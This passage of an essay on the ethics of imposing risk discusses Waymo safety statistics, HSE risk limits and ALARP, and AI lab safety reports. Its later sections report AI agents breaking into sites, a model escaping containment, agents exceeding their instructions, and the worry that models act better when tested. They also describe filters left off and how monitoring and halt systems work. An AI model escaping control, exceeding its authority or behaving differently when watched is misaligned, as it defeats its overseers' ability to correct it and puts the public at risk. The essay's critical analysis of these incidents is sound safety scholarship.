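Neither analysis covers freeways or snow, and neither provides much evidence about deaths. In the institute's data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, we would expect 1.1 fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. There were none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33% chance (e^−1.1) of the same result. Waymo has since driven five times as far and still gives no separate figure for deaths, because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result.

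### Who is hurt

Suppose, in round numbers, that human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes and the fleet has 180. Some of the people hurt in those 180 crashes would almost certainly not have been hurt if humans had been driving.

Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an estimated 404 for human drivers, and 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total but only a sixth of the human total. In most of the rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, the other car ran into the Waymo.

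The individuals change even more. A crash depends on fractions of a second, so if a car brakes a little earlier or pulls away a little later than a human would have, it endangers different people. Assume for simplicity that each crash hurts one person, and let *n* be the number of the 180 who would have been unhurt if humans had been driving. Then the fleet spares 820 + *n* of the original 1,000 people. If *n* is 150, it spares 970 and injures 150 others. Nobody can measure *n*, but it is probably close to 180, since any particular person's chance of being among the original 1,000 was small.

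One of these newly injured people might be a cyclist who would have ridden home unharmed if a human had been driving. Does she have a complaint against the company?

Someone injured by a driverless car can truthfully say that she would have been unhurt without the fleet. But so can someone who is hit the week after a city retimes its traffic lights, even if the new timing halves the number of crashes. If that were enough for a complaint, nobody could make a road safer, and the larger number of people whom the fleet spares would have the same complaint if it were not deployed. The contractualist tests don't help her much either. Her prospects were better with the fleet than without it, and if we look at outcomes instead, the fleet prevents more injuries that are as bad as hers.

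A rights theorist might object that the company injures the cyclist, whereas other people would have injured the 1,000. That difference would matter if the company were sacrificing her to rescue them, but her injury does nothing to protect anyone. The company is doing what others already do lawfully, with less danger to the people around it.

This answer depends on her own prospects having improved, which an overall average can't establish, just as it couldn't for the hospital's patients. In the institute's study, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's longer record is more reassuring, with 9 injury crashes involving cyclists compared with the 65 expected from the benchmark, but no such record exists for some other groups.

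### The freeway bar

People who work on freeways are one of those groups. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol "traffic break", in which officers hold back traffic. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) adds that the bar covers testing without a driver as well as paid rides.

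Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere, although California's order applied only within the state. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the other places affected as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company had also paused freeway driving in May, after several cars entered closed construction sections, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported its return in late July. The November incidents therefore came after the company had tried to fix the problem.

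Is it reasonable to stop a service with such a good record over a handful of incidents in which, Waymo says, nobody was hurt? Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, had argued against that sort of reaction in July. Smart Cities Dive quotes his view that data from millions of miles should settle such questions, not "a single viral video". In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

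Adkins is right about city streets, where anyone who would ban the cars because of one shocking video needs an answer for the people human drivers would then injure. But the freeway ban doesn't conflict with the 82% figure, which includes no freeway miles. The department also didn't have to wait for injuries, because driving past cones towards people on foot at freeway speed showed a specific fault, and that fault had returned after a repair. The road crew, while at work, also benefit little from the fleet's good record at intersections. If their own risk has gone up, the company can't justify it to them by pointing to the average.

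One could still argue that the ban was a mistake. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers on freeways away from roadworks, every ride that moves back to a human driver adds some risk for other people. Neither Waymo nor the state has published the numbers that would show how much. A narrower order might have kept the cars away only from roadworks, but that would have required them to recognise roadworks reliably, which they had failed to do.

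### Which driver should the car have to beat?

Waymo's benchmark is everyone who drives in the area, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues use the same kind of benchmark and say that beating it doesn't make a service "safe". The benchmark compares the cars with how people actually drive rather than how well a person could drive.

The average for all actual drivers, including drunk ones, seems right for measuring the effect on a city, because a car that replaces a drunk driver prevents the crashes that driver would have caused. But a driverless taxi will often replace a taxi driver, who is at work and probably sober, rather than an average driver. Waymo would like to compare its cars with taxi drivers too but says that no public data exist for this.

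Waymo has built a model of a sober, attentive driver and uses it to test how well its cars avoid collisions. It doesn't publish a crash rate against this benchmark, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Some invented figures show how much leaving out impaired and distracted drivers could matter. Suppose they cover a tenth of all miles and cause half of the 1,000 injury crashes. The other drivers cause 500 crashes over nine-tenths of the distance, so they would cause about 556 if they drove all of it. The fleet's 180 is still 68% lower. For the other drivers to do as well as the fleet, the impaired and distracted drivers would have to cause 838 of the 1,000 crashes in their tenth of the miles, which is hard to believe. Comparing the fleet only with newer human-driven cars doesn't close the gap either. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re that Waymo cites, Waymo's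 cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models.

So on surface streets, comparing Waymo with attentive drivers instead of average ones probably doesn't change the verdict. It could easily change the verdict on a weaker system. A car with 700 crashes would do better than the average driver but worse than the attentive drivers in the example.

Any comparison with human drivers also depends on where those drivers live. *Waymo Gets Scientific* (CleanTechnica, 2026) reproduces Waymo research which found that people in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes on surface streets at 8.4 times the rate of people in Boston. A car with half the fatal crash rate of Memphis drivers would still have more than four times the rate of Boston drivers. Deploying it in Memphis would save lives, but a pedestrian there could fairly ask why her neighbours' bad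 driving should lower the standard a company has to meet.

Her question leads to the third possible benchmark, the safest design available. Imagine a talented driver who texts at the wheel and still has fewer crashes than average. If he hits someone while texting, he can't excuse himself by saying that an average driver would have hit more people, because he could have put the phone down. Similarly, suppose a software change would cut the fleet's 180 injury crashes to 140 at little cost, but the company doesn't make it. The forty people it could have spared have a good complaint, and the 1,000 crashes that human drivers would have caused are irrelevant to it.

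However, requiring every car to meet this benchmark before it goes on the road would do harm, because there will always be a safer design next year. Each year of waiting would leave people with human drivers, which would mean 820 extra injury crashes over the distance in the example. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good argument for starting early, but it doesn't excuse a company for leaving out an improvement it could make today. The comparison with humans can help to justify starting a service, but once the service is running, it is fairer to compare it with its own best available version.

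### One trip and millions of trips

A fleet average is a reason that a company can give for accepting a risk, but a driver hardly can. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Johanna Thoma (2022) shows why this matters for how a car should treat risk. An artificial agent that isn't itself morally responsible acts as a proxy for someone else. It may represent the "low-level" agent whose decision it takes over, such as the driver or owner of the car, or the "high-level" agent who controls many such decisions, such as the designer or the regulator. Thoma calls the question of which one it should represent the moral proxy problem, and she argues that the answer changes what the car ought to do.

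In one of Thoma's cases, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside while a car with two people in it comes up from behind in the next lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it will kill the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. Its own passenger is safe either way. The expected deaths are:

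- staying in lane: 0.003 × 1 = 0.003
- changing lanes: 0.001 × 2 = 0.002

A rule of minimising expected deaths requires changing lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay in their lane even after reflection, to rule out killing two people. They are being risk-averse, like the cautious users of the ten-minutes product. Thoma finds nothing irrational or immoral in that, and most drivers will face such a choice at most once or twice in their lives.

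Unlike a single driver, the designer must choose one rule for every time the situation arises, say 100,000 times. Staying in lane leads to 300 expected deaths and changing lanes to 200. The actual totals are likely to be close to these, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over so many cases. The chance of fewer than 250 deaths with the first rule is under 0.1%, and the chance of more than 250 with the second is about 0.7%. A designer who prefers the cautious rule of staying in lane is almost certainly choosing about a hundred additional deaths, which makes caution that was reasonable for a single driver very hard to defend for the designer.

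Both points of view have drawbacks. If the car represents its owner, the owner should perhaps be able to adjust its attitude to risk, as some philosophers have proposed for its other ethical settings, and more people will die overall. If it represents the designer, it will sometimes make choices that its passenger would have rejected, and a company or government will control decisions that individuals used to make. Engineers mostly build systems to maximise the expected value of a goal, so in Thoma's view they have already adopted the designer's point of view without much argument.

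It seems right that they should, at least for cars on public roads. The case for leaving the matter to the owner rests on respect for people's different attitudes to risk, but in this example the owner isn't in any danger. The people in danger are the pedestrian and the two people in the other car, who have no access to the settings. A person-by-person comparison of prospects also favours changing lanes, which replaces a 0.3% risk to one person with a 0.1% risk to each of two.

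Thoma's arithmetic assumes that the 100,000 cases are independent and that the probabilities are correct. For a fleet, the assumption about the probabilities is more worrying. Every car runs the same software, so if the true chance of the fatal crash is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, it is 0.2% in every case, and about 400 people die under the "better" rule instead of 200. Averaging over many cases evens out luck, but it doesn't correct an error that every car shares. The closure near Burlingame is a small example, since three cars made the same error there. Uncertainty about the estimates therefore gives a designer a reason for caution that a single driver lacks, and a reason to test the estimates harder and introduce a new rule to a few cars first.

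Thoma also concludes that it would be unfair to hold riders responsible for a decision that only makes sense across millions of trips. A company that justifies its cars by the fleet's average has taken the designer's point of view, so it can't reasonably shift responsibility for the results to individual riders.

### Depending on other people's decisions

The cyclist's risk may have gone down and the road crew's up, but neither had any say in the change. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) make this lack of say the centre of their account of the ethical risks of AI. They separate three roles people can have in relation to a risk: deciding about it, benefiting from it and being exposed to it. Someone who is exposed but can't decide depends on those who can, and is vulnerable to being dominated by them.

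In republican political theory, "domination" means being subject to someone else's power without any control over how they use it. The usual example is a slave whose kind master may never beat him, but only because he doesn't want to. On this view, a company could cut the danger on the roads by 82% and its relation to pedestrians could still be objectionable, if it could change the cars' behaviour without answering to anybody. Douglas and colleagues hold that decision-makers who fulfil their responsibilities to the people they expose to risk keep those people's dependence on them from becoming domination.

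Pedestrians have always depended on drivers they can't control, but control over the danger used to be spread among millions of people, most of whom also cross roads on foot. A single software release can change overnight how thousands of self-driving cars treat cyclists. But concentrated power is also easier to check. California stopped a dangerous kind of driving throughout the state with one order to one company, which no agency could do with distracted human drivers.

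Whether the public can use this advantage depends partly on what companies disclose. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because other companies release few or no mileage figures. People who share the roads with those companies' cars can't tell whether their risk has gone up or down, which makes it hard for them to object.

The account gives less guidance on how much risk is acceptable. Many people would rather their city had a very safe fleet they couldn't vote on than a dangerous one they could. Domination is better understood as a separate complaint, which a good safety record makes less urgent but doesn't remove.

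### When the patient bears the risk and gets the benefit

In breast screening, by contrast, the woman who bears the risk that the reader will miss a tumour also gains if the reader finds it. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, and a second radiologist read only the mammograms with the highest scores.

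The investigators published the trial's main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening found 338 of the 420 cancers diagnosed in the AI group (80%) and 262 of the 355 in the control group (74%). Doctors diagnosed the other 82 and 93, called "interval" cancers, between one screening and the next. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse, and it did. False alarms were about equally common in both groups, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

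Random assignment gave the investigators a control group to use as a benchmark, which spared them most of the trouble Waymo had in constructing one. The benchmark was also demanding, because it was two trained specialists rather than the average of everybody who might look at an X-ray. Some of the 82 women would probably have had their cancer found earlier under the old system, just as some people hit by a Waymo would have got home safely with a human driver. But the hospital can tell each of the women that the new system gave *her* a better chance, without appealing to benefits for strangers.

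Even here, the totals may somewhat overstate the gain. Some of the additional tumours may have been growing too slowly ever to make the women ill, in which case those women had surgery or radiotherapy for nothing. Usually neither a woman nor her doctor can find out whether hers was one of those tumours.

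## What is required besides a favourable balance of benefit and risk?

The Swedish investigators had evidence from a randomised trial that women did at least as well under the new system as under the old. Suppose the board of the triage hospital had only guessed the figures given earlier, four lives saved for each one lost, when it approved its software. Or suppose it measured them carefully but turned down a cheap alarm that would have prevented half the deaths, or installed the system and never counted the errors again. The expected balance is equally favourable in all three cases, and in each the patients would have a good complaint against the board.

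### How much risk is too much

Britain's numerical limits on risk go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk to workers and the public. When HSE did so, it noted that even the word "tolerable" was new in this setting. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* applies the same scheme to hazards in general.

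The scheme sorts risks into three bands by each person's chance of being killed in a year. A risk above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is unacceptable whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. A risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable", and inspectors would not usually ask for further measures to reduce it. Risks between these limits are tolerable, which means that people may run them for the sake of the benefits, provided that someone has assessed them properly, keeps them as low as reasonably practicable and reviews them from time to time.

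HSE's reason for the upper limit is that weighing costs against benefits never produces one. With the ten-minutes product, if all million users are in danger, each runs a risk of 1 in a million a year, at the bottom of the tolerable band. If only 10,000 are in danger, each is exactly at the limit for the public. If only 100 are, each runs a risk of 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit. Expected-value reasoning treats all three cases alike, but the limit distinguishes them. It protects individuals much as the contractualist tests do, though more crudely, since it takes no account of what the person at risk stands to gain.

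That crudeness matters in medicine. Women in their fifties with back pain faced a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal error by the triage system, which is five times the limit if each visits once a year. But surgeons take larger risks with patients who have good reason to accept them, and HSE wrote its figure for people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". The board should treat HSE's figure as a reason to look at these women separately, not as a ban.

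There is another limit for accidents that kill many people at once. HSE regards an accident at a major industrial site that kills fifty or more as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. It based this on the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks ministers had judged to be just tolerable after improvements. Suppose half a million people live within reach of such a site and the accident would kill fifty of them. Then each resident's annual risk is

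50/500,000 × 1/5,000 = 1 in 50 million,

which is far inside the broadly acceptable band, although the site is at the limit for large accidents. A regulator who looked only at individual risk would miss it.

HSE warns against applying any of these numbers rigidly and says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries keep risks well below them and public concern often determines whether a risk is acceptable before the limits do. Domestic gas kills about one person in 1.5 million each year, but HSE still takes action against landlords who skip safety checks, because the danger falls mainly on their tenants.

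### As low as reasonably practicable

A risk in the tolerable band must still be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable, a rule known as ALARP. The legal test dates from a 1949 case about a coal mine, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. The owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and must make the sacrifice unless the owner can show that it is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

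HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example. A chemical plant will run for 25 years and has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. At 2003 prices, preventing a death is worth £1,336,800 and preventing the three kinds of injury £207,200, £20,500 and £300. The value of removing the risk altogether is the number of casualties × the price × 1/100,000 × 25 years:

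| Harm | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 × £1,336,800 × 0.00025 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 × £207,200 × 0.00025 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 × £20,500 × 0.00025 | £512 |
| Slight injuries | 200 × £300 × 0.00025 | £15 |
| Total | | £9,283 |

An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the company to spend up to £9,283. Under ALARP, the company may refuse only if the cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit, so HSE multiplies that figure by a "disproportion factor", which grows with the danger. HSE thinks a factor above ten is unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

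This calculation leaves out the value of the chemicals the plant makes. ALARP compares the cost of one more safeguard with the harm it would prevent, so a company can't refuse the safeguard by pointing out how useful its plant is. At the same prices, the hospital's one death and two lasting injuries a year come to about £1.75 million. If a second check would prevent half of them, the hospital should pay at least £875,000 a year for it, even though the system already saves four lives for each death it causes. Likewise, the fleet operator can't justify declining a cheap software fix by pointing to the overall benefit of its fleet.

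### Acceptable risk in European AI law

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires residual risk to be acceptable but sets no numerical limits. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for emergency patient triage. The provider must remove or reduce risks by design as far as is technically feasible and control those it can't remove. The remaining risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must then be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against thresholds fixed in advance, which the article lets the provider choose. Article 9 was to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as lifts and toys.

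Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which they can meet by signing a Code of Practice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* shows how the Code's risk acceptance step might work for an imaginary developer. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The developer examines at least four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, and large-scale manipulation. For each, it defines tiers of ability and the safeguards that each tier requires. It then compares its test results with the tiers, adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and goes ahead only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the risks again.

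One of the example tiers covers a model that succeeds half the time on hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. HSE's limits concern how likely someone is to die. To relate this capability to those limits, a company would have to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how many its safeguards would stop, and how much damage the rest would do. METR's draft leaves the developer to decide what is acceptable, and METR says it doesn't believe the framework would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

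One obstacle to adopting HSE's figures is the shortage of past failures to count. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that an accident happens less than once in 5,000 years takes about 15,000 years of operation without an accident (5,000 × 3, since e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). No reactor design has such a record either, but engineers can estimate the chance of a rare accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, which break often enough to count. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts like that. The method can mislead even for ordinary machines, because accidents can happen when every component works as designed. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out that organisations often multiply several small probabilities, get a tiny one and stop worrying.

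A company may also replace its AI model within months, and the old model's record is evidence about the new one only if the two are alike in the ways that matter.

Deliberate misuse poses a problem that pump failure doesn't, because a person looking for a way past a safeguard can learn from failed attempts. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests in testing. Someone who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and someone who adapts after each refusal will probably do better. The risk also depends on how many people try, which can change overnight if one of them publishes a method.

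An ALARP calculation is of very little use to a company when the uncertainty is this large. If the chance of the chemical explosion could be anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million a year, the reasonable sum to spend could be anything from £930,000 to £930. For such cases, HSE advises giving more weight to how bad the consequences would be, and starting from recognised good practice whatever the estimated risk. Neither requires a precise probability. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, for example, the guard must be there however briefly the machine runs.

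### The duty to have good evidence

A company that can't measure a risk has to argue that it is small, and other people can check the argument. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. The fear is that a model able to do research by itself could advance dangerous technology faster than people could make it safe.

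METR reviewed this section in May 2026 and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff about what the model could do. METR criticised the sample size and the questions' wording and coarseness, and noted its earlier finding that such surveys seldom produce well-calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that a model could contribute to the danger by substantially speeding up AI research, long before it could automate it fully.

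Sixteen people is a very small sample. If one in six of a company's staff thought a model could do their job, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. A larger sample would fix that problem but not the others, since a thousand employees can share a mistaken impression of a model they have used for only a few weeks.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. This included METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's published evidence.

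The pattern is similar in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk that the model will act on its own in ways that lead to catastrophe, for example by planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting safety research. METR agreed with Anthropic's rating of this risk as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic had made four claims: its training was unlikely to give the model dangerous goals, its tests had found none, the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests, and the model was too poor at secret reasoning and long-term planning to do much with them. METR agreed or mostly agreed with all of these except the third, which it was uncertain about because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

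That doubt affects the second claim as well, because a clean test result is reassuring only to the extent that a model with bad intentions would have failed the test. The two claims can therefore fail together, even though they look like separate layers of protection. METR also rejected the idea that Opus 4.6 must be safe because it resembled its predecessor. It thought the changes in scale and training were too great for the older model's behaviour to offer strong assurance.

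Here too METR said that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is real evidence, but Anthropic didn't have it when it released the model, and it came from exposing the public to the risk. The engineers who left their bridge unreinforced likewise got strong evidence that it would hold only after they had made their decision.

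Anthropic may have had better grounds than it published. Sometimes the only way to learn how a system behaves is to let people use it, which is a good argument for a small and closely watched release when the worst likely outcome is a bad answer. The argument is much weaker when the outcome could be a catastrophe, because the catastrophe itself might be the first evidence against releasing the system. If people are owed a justification for a risk before they bear it, the evidence has to be good enough by then.

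### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's next report changed some of the February ratings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the August 14 report raised its risk rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its makers would reject) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said that its arguments probably still supported "very low" but that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain.

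Raising the rating while standing by the argument may look inconsistent, but it can be correct. Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000, there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster would then be 1 in 100. The overall chance is

0.99 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 1/100 ≈ 1 in 9,000,

about eleven times what the argument says. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Anthropic's ratings are words, however, so outsiders can't tell whether the step from "very low" to "low" means twice the risk or a hundred times.

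In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had hired them, and many had not gone through background checks that would have stopped even a fairly unskilled attacker. A software setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have flagged suspicious conversations for review.

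When Anthropic discovered this, it had another Claude model search everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to test the models with dangerous requests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public.

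What does this do to a justification that assumed the filters were working? Some invented figures help. Suppose that the filters stop 99% of dangerous requests wherever they run, and that 2% of all traffic bypasses them. If dangerous requests are spread evenly, the share that gets through is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 3%,

three times what the company believed. But people with dangerous aims wouldn't spread themselves evenly. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. For anyone who did, the filters offered no protection at all, however well they had performed in tests.

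So the February argument was unsound, even if its conclusion was roughly right. Anthropic accepts this. It says that the earlier report had not treated the contractor platforms as a possible source of risk, and it now rates the risk its models posed at that time as "low", where it had published "very low". In Gardner's terms, Anthropic can't fully justify having run the risk by appealing to protections that weren't there. It could still have an excuse, if a careful company might have made the same mistake. One fact in its favour is that the same setting that disabled the filters also hid the failure. Against this, someone could probably have found the gap in minutes by typing a forbidden question into a contractor's account. A company that relies on a safeguard to protect the public should check that it is switched on everywhere, so the excuse seems weak. (Whether a court would call the lapse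 negligent is a separate matter.)

The absence of misuse doesn't restore the justification either, since it was luck as far as Anthropic knew at the time, though it does reduce what anyone has to answer for. The lapse is also evidence about the safeguards that nobody has checked yet, as Anthropic acknowledges in saying that other, similar problems are now more likely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) credits the company with revealing a good deal that it didn't have to, but doubts its assurance that it would notice a misbehaving model. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

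### The duty to watch and stop

A justification can fail after deployment, so whoever relies on it has to keep checking whether it still holds and be able to stop if it doesn't. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of a dozen companies and lists conditions for halting deployment and development among their shared elements. Typically, the company commits to stopping if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards for it are ready.

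OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has had to do this more than once. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the first pause, which the company announced in August after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. New monitoring tools were to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff couldn't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they had to pause the training run or evaluation.

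On September 20, a research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the means of shutting it down also failed. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, and its incident report linked that decision to the escape. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and adds that the company expects to have to pause again. The pause lasted until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026),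 in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's current halt system. The system tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the output if the halt system itself breaks down. By contrast, when the setting disabled Anthropic's filters, the conversations continued.

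The 35 seconds count only from the moment someone decides to stop the model. Under the August rules, an alert could take half an hour and the staff's check another half-hour, so a model might act without authority for an hour before the 35 seconds began. Even that limit holds only if the monitoring detects the problem. In a later incident, contractors obtained improper access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the access had already been open for several weeks.

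Stopping only in response to alarms also means that training continues unless someone finds a reason to halt it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes instead that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. This would put the burden of proof on the party creating the risk, as the court did in *Edwards*. OpenAI describes full safety cases as something to aim for. These are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and regulators of aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. OpenAI admits that such arguments are harder to make rigorously for AI than for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

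The value of a safety case depends on who can reject it. If the company that wants to continue training both writes and judges it, shifting the burden of proof may not change many decisions. In August, Anthropic told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Only days earlier, it had published its account of the missing biological filters. Those filters and guardrails are different safeguards, but the episode is a reason to seek an outside opinion on a company's safety claims.

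### How organisations get used to risk

Companies can come to accept risks they would once have refused, usually without deciding to outright. Kroll and colleagues begin their account of how this happens with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. Some people at NASA and its contractors already knew about the weakness. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called what happened "normalization of deviance": social, organisational and economic pressures obscured the warnings, and the organisation came to treat a known fault as ordinary.

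Each success makes the next warning easier to dismiss. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger accident. But if each launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights (0.96²⁴). A run of good results can rule out a very frequent failure, but it gives little evidence about a rare one. The same caution applies when an AI model's first weeks of public use pass without incident.

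Incentives can have the same effect. Kroll and colleagues argue that business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8. The company told regulators that the subsystem had performed well in a military tanker, although the version in the new aircraft differed in important ways. Fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues also warn that risk management can become an end in itself, with staff completing assessments that nobody acts on.

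Anthropic's change to one of its own thresholds could be an example of drift. The threshold for novel biological weapons used to refer to AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now refers to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. The company could fairly reply that the old wording was too broad, since a good textbook also helps significantly. Rules written before anyone had seen the technology will sometimes need loosening. But a company has the strongest motive to find a rule badly worded when its products are about to break it, so it should have to persuade someone who doesn't gain from the change. Anthropic's oversight trust had the power to order an outside review of the August report and had not used it.

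Kroll and colleagues take their lessons from disasters. Plenty of organisations rush their work and ignore pessimists without causing a catastrophe, so we can't learn from disasters alone how much these habits raise the risk. They also dismiss concern about hypothetical future AI, which is the subject of some of the companies' ratings. But the recent cases fit their central claim well, which is that safety depends on the whole system of people, software and incentives, and that good components don't guarantee it. The biological filter failed because of a setting, a hiring arrangement and a risk assessment that left out both, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the filter was bad at recognising dangerous requests.

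The proposed remedies are mostly organisational, such as senior staff with responsibility for safety, honest self-examination after near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons" who habitually look for what is wrong. These cost little compared with training a large model, so it is difficult to argue under ALARP that they aren't reasonably practicable.

### Does care only delay the benefits?

One objection is that meeting these requirements takes time, and people die in the meantime. The triage system saves a net three lives a year, so one or two more patients died because the hospital ran a six-month trial first. Nobody will identify these patients, and their families won't ask the board for an explanation. A board that fears blame may therefore give too much weight to the deaths its software causes, compared with those it could have prevented.

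The objection also exposes a gap in ALARP. HSE tells companies to count only the costs they bear themselves when they decide whether a safeguard is worthwhile. This is sensible for a chemical plant, where a delay mainly costs the owner money. But delaying a system that saves lives harms patients, and leaving out that harm would make almost any further precaution look reasonable.

But the cost of waiting has to be compared with what the waiting might reveal. Suppose there is some chance *q* that the hospital is badly wrong about its system, which will still save four patients a year but kill forty, a net loss of 36. The board can install it now and discover the truth after a year, or run a six-month trial first and install it for the other six months only if it is good. Over the year, the expected net lives saved are:

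- installing now: 3(1 − *q*) − 36*q*
- trial first: 1.5(1 − *q*)

The two are equal when *q* is 4%. On average, the trial saves lives if the board is less than 96% sure of its system, but above 96% the objector is right and the trial leads to more deaths.

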